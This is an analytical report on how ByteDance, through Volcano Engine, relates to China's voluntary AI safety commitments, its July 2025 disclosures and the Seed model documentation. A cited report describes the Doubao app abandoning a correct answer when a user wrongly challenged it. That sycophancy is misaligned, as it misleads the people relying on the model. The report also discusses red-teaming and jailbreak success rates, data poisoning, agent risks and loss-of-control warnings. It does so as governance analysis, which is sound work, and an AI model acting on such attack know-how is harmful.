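# ByteDance and the July 2025 disclosures under China's AI Safety Commitments

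## The December 2024 pledge and ByteDance's place in it

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) are six voluntary promises about how companies develop, test and run AI. Seventeen Chinese companies signed them in December 2024, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, took part through a subsidiary, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. The text contains no penalty for signatories that don't keep the commitments.

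The alliance, AIIA for short, is an industry body that works under the guidance of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the same ministry. CAICT provides AIIA's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to the announcement that accompanied *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a revised version of the pledge (the 2025 Framework) from CnAISDA, a network of Chinese AI safety institutions. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, says the academy drafted the original commitments and released them through AIIA. The pledge is therefore formally self-regulation by industry, but a state institute drafted it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise, dates the signing to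 24 December.

ByteDance's research division, Seed, builds the company's AI models, some of which carry the Seed name. Doubao is both the company's consumer chatbot and the brand under which it sells many of its models. One of them, the language model Doubao-Pro, came out on 15 May 2024, according to the Chongqing newspaper 重庆晚报 (2024). Volcano Engine, the cloud subsidiary, sells other companies access to the models. *生成式AI安全白皮书* (2025), its white paper on the security of generative AI, presents Volcano Engine as a trustworthy and compliant base on which customers can run AI. People can therefore use a ByteDance model either directly through the Doubao app or through another company's product that runs on Volcano Engine.

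### The six commitments

Each commitment is a short paragraph without figures or deadlines, so the wording gives only a rough idea of what would count as keeping it. CAICT's follow-up makes this slightly clearer. Concordia AI reports that the academy asked signatories for details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use in safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as references.

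The first commitment, on organisation, requires a signatory to designate a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams, take precautions when releasing open-source models, and manage risk throughout development and deployment. The signatory must also define "realistic" risk baselines, meaning the level of risk that its systems must not exceed. A company could show that it had done this by identifying the responsible post, explaining whether the safety team can delay a launch, and providing the baselines with a record of how a particular model measured against them. An organisation chart would show only the leader and the teams. The Chinese wording in the 2025 Framework describes baselines that fit "actual needs" (符合实际需求), which lets the company set the level.

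Under the second commitment, a company agrees to red-team each model before releasing or updating it, which means having specialists attack it in search of harmful behaviour. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These are all fields where customers might use the model, and they do not include weapons development or cyberattacks. Good evidence of compliance would be a dated report for each version, describing who attacked the model, what they tried, how often they succeeded and what the developers changed before launch. Because the commitment extends to updates, a report on one flagship model would not cover its successors.

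Under the third commitment, companies agree to detect and deal with poisoning of their training data, in which someone plants corrupted examples to distort what a model learns. They also agree to protect operational data with encryption and access controls, and to stop models from leaking business secrets, private information or files users have uploaded. An outside auditor can check encryption and access rights fairly easily, but poisoning is harder to check because usually only the developer can inspect the full training set. A credible account would describe how the company detects poisoning and give the results of deliberate attempts to extract private data from the finished model.

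The fourth commitment covers the hardware and software on which AI systems run. Signatories agree to monitor this infrastructure, carry out regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and maintain an emergency procedure that sets out clear responsibilities and that they improve after each incident. A company could show that it does this by disclosing a test schedule, a summary of the weaknesses testers found and an account of a real incident. Much of the commitment is ordinary cloud security, which a business like Volcano Engine needs whether or not it sells AI.

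Under the fifth commitment, transparency, companies agree to "proactively disclose" their safety governance measures, to give clear information about what a model can do, where it applies and where it falls short, and to inform the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. A company that published nothing would break this commitment even if it had an excellent safety team, so the descriptions of safety practice that eighteen companies published in July 2025 are part of compliance as well as evidence about it. But the text sets no minimum level of detail, and a company could plausibly claim to have met the disclosure clause with a few general paragraphs that show little about the other five commitments.

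The last commitment is to frontier safety research. It covers bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied intelligence (mostly robots). Signatories agree to share their findings with the public and to build systems that help with pressing social problems. (The 2025 Framework reworded this commitment and added a seventh.) Outsiders can check this commitment without the company's help by looking for public papers and datasets, but they can't tell from a paper whether the company applied the findings to its own products.

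### Which part of ByteDance signed

"Beijing Volcano Engine Technology Co., Ltd." is third on AIIA's list of the seventeen first signatories. None of the companies on the list has ByteDance, Douyin (its Chinese video app), Doubao or Seed in its name. More companies joined afterwards, and CAICT counted 22 signatories in its January 2026 report.

The pledge has no clause on parent companies, subsidiaries or affiliates, so it is unclear whether the signature of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud subsidiary, binds the division that trains the models or the team that runs the chatbot. The pledge refers to safety teams "within the enterprise", which could mean Volcano Engine alone or ByteDance as a whole.

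Under the narrow reading, in which the pledge binds only Volcano Engine, several of the promises would be nearly empty. Without help, Volcano Engine can encrypt its customers' data, test its own servers and attack a finished model to test it. But it needs the cooperation of the people who built the model to inspect training data for poisoning or to retrain the model after a bad test result. It therefore seems reasonable to expect Seed to meet these promises, at least for the models that Volcano Engine sells.

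The case is weaker for the Doubao app. A consumer chatbot usually adds its own instructions and filters to the underlying model, and it raises separate questions about children and the storage of private conversations. Volcano Engine could keep all six promises for its business customers even if the app's operators had made none of them.

ByteDance's choice of signatory looks narrow compared with Alibaba's. Alibaba also has a separate cloud company, Alibaba Cloud Computing, but signed as Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd. However, Volcano Engine seems to represent the ByteDance group in some safety work. It is among the drafting organisations of TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to the safe use of AI from China's national cybersecurity standards committee. This is thin evidence, because Alibaba Cloud is on the same list and cloud companies may simply do this kind of work. A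 statement from ByteDance about which products the signature covers would settle the matter. Without one, the pledge clearly applies to Volcano Engine's own services, probably covers Seed's work on the models sold there, and may or may not extend to the app.

### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

Seven months earlier, on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from several continents had agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Seoul text is also voluntary and has much in common with the Chinese pledge. Both cover red-teaming, clear internal responsibility, public information about what models can and cannot do, research into risks, and the use of AI on large social problems. Some phrases are identical. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, sees good reason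 to think that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, and notes that the Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure security and a specific line on open-source releases.

The largest gap concerns what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous. Companies that signed in Seoul agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how they chose them, and publish a safety framework before the February 2025 summit in Paris. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk below the threshold.

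The closest Chinese equivalent is the risk baseline. Signatories agree to define one, but the text does not tie it to severe risks, attach any consequence to exceeding it, or explicitly commit them to publishing it. The fifth commitment could be read to cover baselines as a "governance measure", but a company could also cite the wording to defend keeping its baselines private.

Suppose red-teamers find, a week before launch, that a new model substantially helps someone plan a cyberattack, and no available fix works well enough. A company that had followed the Seoul text would compare the result with its published threshold. If the risk exceeded that threshold, the company would have to withhold the model or openly break its commitment. Under the Chinese text, the company would have kept its promise to test, and it would follow whatever risk-management process it had set up internally. It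 could then release the model without breaking any of the six commitments.

The Seoul commitments also have weaknesses. Companies choose their own thresholds, and they may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal commercial secrets and harm them out of proportion to the public benefit. The commitments apply only to frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, whereas the Chinese pledge covers AI more broadly. Still, the Seoul text gives outsiders definite promises to hold a company to. It also obliges signatories to explain how, if at all, governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing risks. The Chinese text has only a general line in its preamble about accepting the oversight of all stakeholders.

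ByteDance did not sign in Seoul. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories, although Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese firms before the summit. On 7 February 2025 the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported four additions: Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. These brought the total to twenty, the number CAICT also gives for September 2025. The three Chinese companies on the Seoul list also signed AIIA's pledge, while ByteDance, through Volcano Engine, signed only AIIA's.

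### The rules that apply to Doubao anyway

Chinese AI companies also face legal duties that do not depend on any pledge. Providers of generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and file the service with the authorities before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China oversees this process, which covers general-purpose public chatbots such as Doubao. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk governance, counted 252 generative AI products that had completed filing by November 2024. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, recorded seven new filings for AI services on phones in July 2026. It also noted that interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect that month. These measures could matter for Doubao wherever it acts as a companion.

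The detailed criteria are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies as a law does. Its practical force comes from the filing system, which it explicitly supports. It applies to organisations that offer generative AI to the public through an interactive interface, such as an app, or a programmable one that lets other software call the model. ByteDance offers both, so which subsidiary signed what is far less important for the standard than for the pledge.

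The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The remaining two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information. When assessors sample a model's output, at least 90 percent of the sample must be free of all 31 risks.

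An appendix of reference methods describes how to test for this. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each other risk, and updates it at least once a month. It also builds a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer. The latter includes questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, presumably so that a provider cannot pass by having its model refuse every sensitive question.

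The standard also requires providers to reject a data source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must tell users about a service's limitations, the models it uses and the personal information it collects. For programmable interfaces, they must put this information in the documentation. They do not have to publish their test results. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and fast release cycles in Chinese AI.

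These rules overlap heavily with the pledge's promises on testing, data and transparency. They also grew out of a technical document that the cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024, ten months before the signing. A company that responded to the pledge by describing its content filters, question banks and user notices would mostly be describing work that regulators already expected. The pledge adds more on risk baselines, a responsible leader for AI safety, and research on agents and robots, which the standard barely covers. None of the 31 risks explicitly covers help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model that escapes human control, so a high pass rate on the official test would provide very little information about those dangers.

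## What was published in July 2025

The filing rules do not require companies to publish their safety tests, so outsiders depend largely on what companies choose to disclose. In July 2025 CAICT and AIIA launched a website where eighteen companies described how they were meeting the commitments. CAICT had been collecting the material since March, the deadline for signatories to submit their details. According to Concordia AI, the aim was to compile best practices that could guide the industry, which is different from checking whether each company had met its commitments.

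The site appeared around the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, which ran from 26 to 28 July that year. In an announcement reposted by the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025), CAICT wrote that China had used the conference to promote what leading companies were doing under their voluntary commitments, and that foreign participants had praised it highly. The disclosures were therefore partly meant for a foreign audience.

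### Who took part

In its January 2026 report, CAICT counts 18 companies that made disclosures and 43 "typical practices", including the structure of safety teams, risk-management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. CAICT sorts the practices under six headings that match the six commitments of December 2024.

By July 2025 five companies had joined the original seventeen signatories. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a recap of the conference, lists them as the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. None of the five is known mainly for building large AI models. The total was still 22 in January 2026, so the list does not seem to have grown in the months after the conference.

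CAICT does not name the eighteen companies, but the totals narrow the possibilities slightly. If every company that disclosed was a signatory, the eighteen must include at least one of the five newcomers and at least thirteen of the original seventeen signatories.

### A shared list or company reports

The two descriptions of the site differ slightly. Concordia AI described "brief summaries of 43 common practices" and found little in them about individual companies. CAICT called them typical practices of the disclosing companies. The Chinese word for "typical", 典型, often means "exemplary" in official writing, so CAICT may have picked out good examples.

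The site has 43 practices, fewer than two and a half per company. If each of the eighteen companies had described one practice for each of the six commitments, it would have 108. The lower number also suggests that CAICT merged or left out some of what it received, although most companies may instead have covered only some of the commitments.

The site is therefore more likely to be a shared list arranged by commitment, perhaps with companies named as examples, than eighteen full reports. But CAICT also writes that the eighteen companies disclosed their work on all six commitments, and the site could hold longer company entries behind the summaries.

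An accurate summary of common industry practice may not show what a single company did. If one of the 43 summaries states that companies attack their models before release and fix the flaws they find, a reader still can't tell whether ByteDance did this for a particular Doubao model. A company report could include that information, but only if the company chose to disclose it.

CAICT's own report gives some idea of how much detail it was willing to publish about Chinese companies. Its passage on safety teams describes how Microsoft set up a committee and later an office for responsible AI, and how IBM brought privacy, legal and security specialists together in one office. It then adds one sentence noting that Tencent, Alibaba and others have also set up bodies to govern AI safety. The report appeared about six months after the site had listed team structures among the companies' disclosures.

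CAICT treats risk baselines similarly. Its Chinese example is Alibaba, which has set requirements for its products on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For the most dangerous capabilities, it cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAICT cites no Chinese company's published baseline for severe risks, although one would have been an obvious example in a report on Chinese industry practice. It may simply have preferred well-known foreign examples.

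CAICT is more specific about ordinary security work. The speech-recognition and AI company iFlytek, one of the first signatories, audits its training platform's code and runs simulated attacks on the interfaces customers use to reach its models. Tencent has built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI software component for weaknesses. CAICT doesn't indicate whether either example comes from the July disclosures, but both show that a company can describe a practice concretely without revealing much.

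There is also no sign that anyone tested the companies' disclosures before they went online. In July 2025 CAICT promised to follow up with "disclosure actions" and testing. Six months later, its report still described testing as a future step that could ensure that what companies disclose is true and works in practice. The report suggested controlled test environments and cooperation with third parties. It also cited a Singapore pilot in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common framework and the organisers published the results.

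CAICT already runs the AI Safety Benchmark with more than 30 organisations, testing large models with over twenty attack methods and more than a million test items. An auditor could use a benchmark like this to check a company's account of how well its model resists attack, but would have to look inside the company to establish whether the safety team has the power to delay a launch or whether staff follow the emergency procedure.

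### ByteDance's entry

It is unconfirmed whether ByteDance was among the eighteen. The disclosure site should settle this, but attempts to open it failed. Searches for the commitments together with the Chinese names of ByteDance (字节跳动), Volcano Engine (火山引擎) and Doubao (豆包) found no entry.

Based on the totals, ByteDance probably took part. If only signatories disclosed, at least thirteen of the seventeen original signatories did, so one picked at random would have had at least a 76 percent chance of being among them. But companies that have little to report, or that guard their methods closely, are more likely to be missing, and the totals don't show whether ByteDance is one of them.

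CAICT's January 2026 report mentions two ByteDance products, but not in connection with the pledge. The news app Toutiao reported blocking more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content in 2024, and TikTok has adopted a technical standard for recording where images and videos come from. Both examples concern content that users see on ByteDance's platforms, and neither bears directly on how Seed tests its models.

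If an entry exists, the name on it would matter almost as much as the content. CAICT observes that in large companies one business department usually handles AI safety and struggles to coordinate the research, IT and legal teams it needs. A useful entry would therefore have to identify the models it covers and the part of the group responsible for each safeguard.

### The 2025 Framework

The pledge changed during the same conference. On 26 July CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, launched the 2025 Framework with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development, a second government-affiliated think tank. The launch took place at a plenary session on development and safety hosted by CnAISDA. According to Concordia AI, this was the first main forum or plenary at WAIC to focus explicitly on safety.

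CnAISDA's members had announced it in February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, and described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States and other countries. Its founding members were three universities and research institutes, three state-backed laboratories and two think tanks, one of them CAICT, but no companies. At the July plenary, an official from a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, confirmed that the government had supported CnAISDA's creation.

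CnAISDA had little capacity to run a company pledge. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), an article by guest contributors, describes it as a coalition without dedicated staff or a budget, built mainly to represent China in international discussions. CAICT continued to do the work, and a new sentence in the preamble of the 2025 Framework puts it in charge of the initiative. CnAISDA added the backing of several prominent institutions and a name that foreign governments would recognise.

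The first five commitments are the same apart from small changes of wording, such as "security and safety" where the English text of 2024 often had "safety" alone. The sixth changed much more:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Assess risks in new applications | Assess and prevent misuse |
| Risks named | Bias, discrimination, "uncontrollable elements" | Misuse in frontier fields and high-risk scenarios |
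| Technologies named | Agents and embodied intelligence | None |
| Research findings | Share with the public | Share with the public |

The new version is stricter in one respect, since companies must now prevent misuse as well as study risks. Under the 2024 text, a company could release a model that its own red-teamers had found helpful for planning a cyberattack. Under the 2025 text, releasing the same model unchanged would be hard to reconcile with the company's promise to prevent potential misuse in high-risk scenarios. But the company would still decide for itself whether a cyberattack counts as such a scenario and whether, say, monitoring suspicious accounts is enough prevention.

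The 2025 Framework doesn't define "high-risk scenarios". The term may refer to the dangers Yu raised at the plenary, where he warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If so, the Framework could have named them. At the same conference, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, published a risk-management framework that does name specific dangers. It sets red lines and early warning signs for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and several others.

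The new wording also drops the phrase "uncontrollable elements", the closest the 2024 text came to addressing loss of human control over AI. Misuse means that a person uses a system to do harm, but the dropped phrase could also cover an agent that causes harm nobody intended, for instance by deleting files during a routine task. The change appeared at a conference where Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed China's Politburo in April, warned that systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond human control. The general duty to prevent risks "in frontier fields" might still cover such cases, but a company could now satisfy the more specific parts of the commitment without studying its agents.

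The seventh commitment is new. Companies agree to take part in international discussions of AI safety and to share what they have learned about identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also agree to support public education and skills training to narrow the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who don't. Sharing evaluation methods with foreign developers would be valuable, but a company could claim to have met much of the commitment by sending speakers to conferences and running training courses.

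This emphasis suits CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, judged before the conference that the government backed the network mainly to take part in global discussions. It also expected WAIC to be an early test of the network's influence at home, based partly on whether concrete commitments followed. The 2025 Framework is a modest result by that measure. Its one new safety duty leaves the central term undefined, and its one entirely new commitment is mostly about dialogue and education.

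It is also unclear which companies the new text binds. The original pledge ended with a list of companies, but the 2025 Framework, as CAICT published it, lists none and names CnAISDA's members as its initiators. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from this second round. Their absence could mean that they refused to sign, or only that the text had no company signatories. CAICT's announcement points to the second explanation, because it presents work with the signatory companies on putting the 2025 Framework into practice as the next step. The website added the five newcomers to the original list of seventeen.

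Volcano Engine's December 2024 signature therefore still stands, but there is no evidence that ByteDance has accepted the wider sixth commitment or the seventh. The July disclosures could not provide such evidence, even if ByteDance took part, because CAICT had collected them under the original six headings.

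## What ByteDance's other documents show about Doubao and Seed

ByteDance publishes much about its models outside the pledge. Volcano Engine's white paper describes the safeguards around the models it sells, and its *Data Processing Addendum* (2021) sets contractual limits on what the company may do with customers' data. Seed publishes technical reports on individual models, called model cards, including the *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026).

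None of these documents is the July 2025 disclosure, so they are evidence of how ByteDance works, or says it works, but not of what it told CAICT. The white paper cites a State Council policy from August 2025, so it came out after CAICT's site, and the two model cards date from 2026.

| Commitment | Best public evidence | What a reader would still want |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Certified AI management system; a Responsible AI team at Seed | A named leader, the team's power to delay a launch, risk baselines |
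| Testing | A described process of attacks and question banks; capability scores | Attack results for each model |
| Data | Encryption, customer-held keys, filtering of training data | A method for finding poisoned data; results of attempts to extract private data |
| Infrastructure | Simulated attacks, a bug bounty, one named flaw and its repair | A test schedule and a summary of findings |
| Transparency | The white paper and model cards themselves | Known safety weaknesses of each model |
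| Research | Tools for restraining agents | Risk assessments of ByteDance's own agents |

### Safeguards in the white paper

Volcano Engine wrote the white paper for companies that might run AI on its cloud. In a closing notice, it calls the contents a general introduction, makes no express or implied promise about the products, and refers customers to their signed contracts. The paper therefore describes how the safeguards should work, and customers could not rely on it as a guarantee.

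Much of the document divides responsibility for safety between Volcano Engine and its customers. A customer that rents processors or trains its own model on Volcano Engine's platform is responsible for that model's safety from training to daily operation. If the customer uses a Doubao model, Volcano Engine does more of the work. It has completed the required filings, controls the model's output and inspects the model regularly. The customer must still file any service it offers to the public, and may need extra moderation if it fine-tunes the model or serves children. A good test result for a Doubao model would therefore be weak evidence that a customer's modified version is safe.

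The account of testing matches the second commitment most closely. According to Volcano Engine, an attack team works on a regular schedule with the staff who review and label content. They use several question banks based on GB/T 45654, the national standard behind the filing system, and feed the problems they find back into training. Before launch, the model has to pass a final safety scan and an approval gate. The company then releases it gradually and has a plan for rolling it back.

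The company also sorts problem outputs into three levels. The model answers "red line" cases with a stock reply and high-risk ones with an officially approved position. In grey areas, it adds softer language and guidance on values.

This process is plausible and more specific than anything in the pledge. But Volcano Engine gives no test dates or pass rates, and does not say which version of Doubao the process applies to. If the question banks follow the standard closely, they will contain few questions that test whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

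Volcano Engine follows a second national standard, GB/T 45652, for training data. Volcano Engine grades risky material on three levels and updates its cleaning rules every week, and political content is first on its list of targets. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, a Georgetown translation of the draft standard, notes that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Volcano Engine names data poisoning as a risk, but its description of data cleaning is mostly about banned and low-quality material, and it doesn't explain how it would find corrupted examples planted on purpose.

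The paper is strongest on customers' data. Volcano Engine encrypts conversations on their way to an isolated computing environment, promises not to keep them afterwards, and lets customers hold their own encryption keys. Customers who choose the most secure option can download a report on the environment that ran their job and verify it themselves offline.

In the data agreement, Volcano Engine also promises not to use customer data for advertising, profiling or research into new products unless the customer's instructions allow it or the user separately consents. The company first published this agreement in 2021, so some of its work on data protection began years before the pledge.

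Volcano Engine also lists nearly twenty certifications and audits. The most relevant is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which the company obtained in February 2025, two months after signing the pledge. It also lists a "trustworthy AI" certificate from CAICT. A management certificate is decent evidence that a company has assigned responsibilities and written procedures, but it does not show how often a particular model gives a dangerous answer.

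There is less evidence about the people in charge. The menu on ByteDance Seed's website lists Responsible AI as one of eight teams but doesn't show whether the team has any say over launches. The white paper's closest equivalent to a risk baseline is a rule against launching anything with a high-severity or critical risk. Volcano Engine does not define those levels, and the rule appears in a passage on cloud infrastructure, so it may concern software flaws more than model behaviour.

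The company describes at least one concrete infrastructure case, in which it found that a serious flaw, CVE-2023-34335, affected the firmware that manages its servers. It reports that it upgraded all the affected machines.

### What the Seed model reports measure

Seed's model cards are far more precise than the white paper, but they concentrate on what the models can do. The Seed1.8 card sorts its evaluation into language, vision and agentic abilities. The Seed2.0 card adds scientific and economically valuable tasks, and compares the models with rivals from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on dozens of benchmarks. Neither card includes safety as an evaluation category, and the results chapters of the Seed2.0 card contain no tests of how the models respond to harmful requests or resist attacks.

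Some of the results are still relevant to the pledge, because the second commitment also covers performance in fields such as healthcare and education. Seed2.0 Pro, the largest model in the family, scored 57.7 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. GPT-5.2 scored 63.3, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored below 40. On Seed's own test of school education, Seed2.0 Pro came first of five models with 62.8.

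Seed2.0 Pro did much worse on factual accuracy. It scored 71.2 on FactScore, which checks the individual facts in a model's answers, while its four rivals all scored above 90. The smaller Lite and Mini versions scored 62.4 and 50.4. ByteDance Seed describes the family's resistance to such errors as "competitive, with room for further improvement", which seems generous. Elsewhere in the card, it is more candid about "considerable gaps" with Claude in coding and a clear lag behind Gemini in specialised knowledge. The fifth commitment calls for this kind of information about a model's limits.

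The card also presents some safety-relevant material only as a demonstration of skill. In one example, Seed2.0 works out how to break a simplified cipher, recovers the key and decrypts 100 messages. This isn't alarming in itself, because the cipher is a benchmark exercise, but a safety evaluator would want to know how well the skill carries over to real systems and whether the model would refuse to attack one.

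ByteDance released the open model Seed-OSS-36B on 20 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to a listing on NVIDIA's developer site, *bytedance / seed-oss-36b-instruct* (2025). Anyone can download the model and run it without Volcano Engine's filters or monitoring. The first commitment requires precautions for open releases, and for Seed-OSS these would have to be in the model itself or in the information that comes with it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for this purpose, which includes warnings that safety properties may not carry over to modified versions and that a little extra training can weaken them.

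ByteDance's corporate reporting seems to add little. Huanqiu's *字节跳动发布2025企业社会责任报告,首次附刊《抖音算法社会价值报告》* (2026), a news article on the company's latest social responsibility report in China, mentions privacy, information security and the protection of minors, but not safety tests of Doubao models. By March 2026, those models were processing more than 120 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) a day.

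### Tests by outsiders

An outside test of an early 2025 model gives some of the numbers that ByteDance's documents lack. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) compared Doubao-1.5-pro with other Chinese models on two sets of risky prompts. Doubao's attack success rate was 26.3 percent for discriminatory content and 25.6 percent for commercial misconduct. Alibaba's Qwen-Max had an average rate of 3.6 percent. On one of the two sets, Doubao came last among the models without extended reasoning, just below DeepSeek-V3.

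The researchers chose prompts to provoke failures, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of Doubao's everyday answers on such subjects were harmful, and they aren't comparable with the national standard's 90 percent pass mark. The model is also several generations old. Still, Volcano Engine says that all the Doubao models it offers have completed the required filings, so filing alone apparently doesn't make a model hard to attack.

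Outsiders' tests can also be hard to link to a specific model. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites a May 2026 report in which the Doubao app changed its answer after a user wrongly challenged it. That report did not identify the model behind the app, so the result isn't evidence about any particular Seed release.

### Testing before release: the case of Seed2.0 Pro

Seed2.0 Pro is a useful example because it serves both ByteDance's consumers and its business customers. ByteDance released the Seed2.0 series on 14 February 2026, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Unveils Doubao 2.0 AI Model to Tackle Complex Tasks* (2026). ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) announced that the Pro model was available in the Doubao app and through Volcano Engine. A proper safety report on the model would therefore inform both groups, whichever part of ByteDance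 the pledge binds.

The checklist in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* was designed for open models, but it is a reasonable guide to what such a report should contain. It covers the size of the test set, the date, whether people or another model graded the answers, and how often jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) succeeded. The table below applies similar questions to Seed2.0 Pro, using the white paper, the launch announcement and the evaluation chapters of the model card.

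| What a reader needs | What the documents supply |
|---|---|
| Which model, released when | Name and launch date |
| Who tested its safety | An attack team, described in general terms |
| When they tested it | Nothing specific to this model |
| Which harms they tested for | The national standard's 31 risks, if the usual process applied |
| How many prompts, and who graded the answers | Nothing |
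| Result | Accuracy scores, but no success rate for attacks |
| Changes before launch | A general statement that problems go back into training |

The documents fully answer only the first question. Most of the partial answers come from the white paper, which is older than the model, so they apply to the model only if ByteDance followed the same process in 2026.

Seed already reports other tests in the necessary detail. It tested how well Seed2.0 Pro follows complex instructions in Chinese, using 912 test cases across 17 dimensions, and published the scores alongside those of Seed1.8. For example, Seed2.0 Pro scored 93.62 on instructions about emojis, up from 92.14. A similar table for harmful requests would fill most of the gaps above and would not have to reveal the prompts that worked.

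Such a table would soon need replacing. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) introduced the next generation on 23 June, and ByteDance updated the Pro version again on 15 September. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* recommends separate tests of the dated Pro version, the Lite model and a third version that ByteDance changes continuously. Under the second commitment, each should also have its own safety test. The continuously changing version is the hardest to test, because a result from one week may not hold the next.

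### The Doubao phone

In December 2025 a ByteDance agent had problems that testing the model alone would probably have missed. OECD's *ByteDance AI Smartphone Triggers App Restrictions and User Harms in China*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a smartphone whose Doubao assistant could control the phone's functions and operate apps by itself. Major apps restricted or blocked the assistant. Some users had their accounts suspended, couldn't log in or experienced crashes, and there were complaints about privacy. ByteDance then disabled some of the assistant's functions in financial and gaming apps. The database summary is AI-generated, so its details should be treated with some caution.

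The summary does not give the app companies' reasons, but some are easy to guess. To an app company, an assistant tapping through a logged-in account can look much like a bot or a thief. The companies may also have commercial motives, since people who let an assistant shop for them see fewer advertisements.

Volcano Engine's white paper, from the same year, describes much of the underlying problem as four weaknesses of agents: they rely on untrustworthy input, act with excessive permissions, work from ambiguous instructions and send out information without enough control. On its own cloud, Volcano Engine gives each agent a separate identity and checks the rights of both the agent and the user before granting access. A tool called AgentArmor tracks how an agent uses data and can block actions that break the rules.

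These defences are harder to apply on a phone. An assistant that operates another company's app generally uses the phone owner's account, and the app can't check the assistant's separate identity unless the two companies have agreed on a way to do so.

Agents also make ordinary mistakes. The Seed2.0 card shows the model operating design software by clicking on the screen. It opens the wrong tool, closes the error message and carries on. In a video editor, it misses double-clicks and selects the wrong effect. It recovers each time, and the errors do little harm, but in a banking app one wrong tap could send money to a stranger. ByteDance was therefore sensible to withdraw functions from financial apps, though it did so only after the product had reached users.

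The original sixth commitment covers research into the risks of agents. For this phone, a serious assessment would have involved testing the assistant in the most popular apps, checking how their security systems reacted, and deciding which actions needed the owner's approval. The 2025 Framework's duty to prevent misuse fits this case poorly, because the users who lost access to their accounts were apparently using the phone as ByteDance intended.

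## How outside analysts judged the pledge and the disclosures

Most outside analysis of the pledge covers the scheme as a whole and usually names ByteDance only in a list. Analysts disagree mainly about whether Chinese and Western companies mean the same thing by "safety" and how valuable the July 2025 disclosures were.

### Convergence or political control

A month after the signing, Singer described a "surprising consensus" among leading Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. He pointed to the similar wording and to China's pattern of launching its own version of an idea shortly before joining the international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI. Singer hoped that AIIA's pledge would likewise lead more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments. Two more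 signed within weeks, but ByteDance was not one of them.

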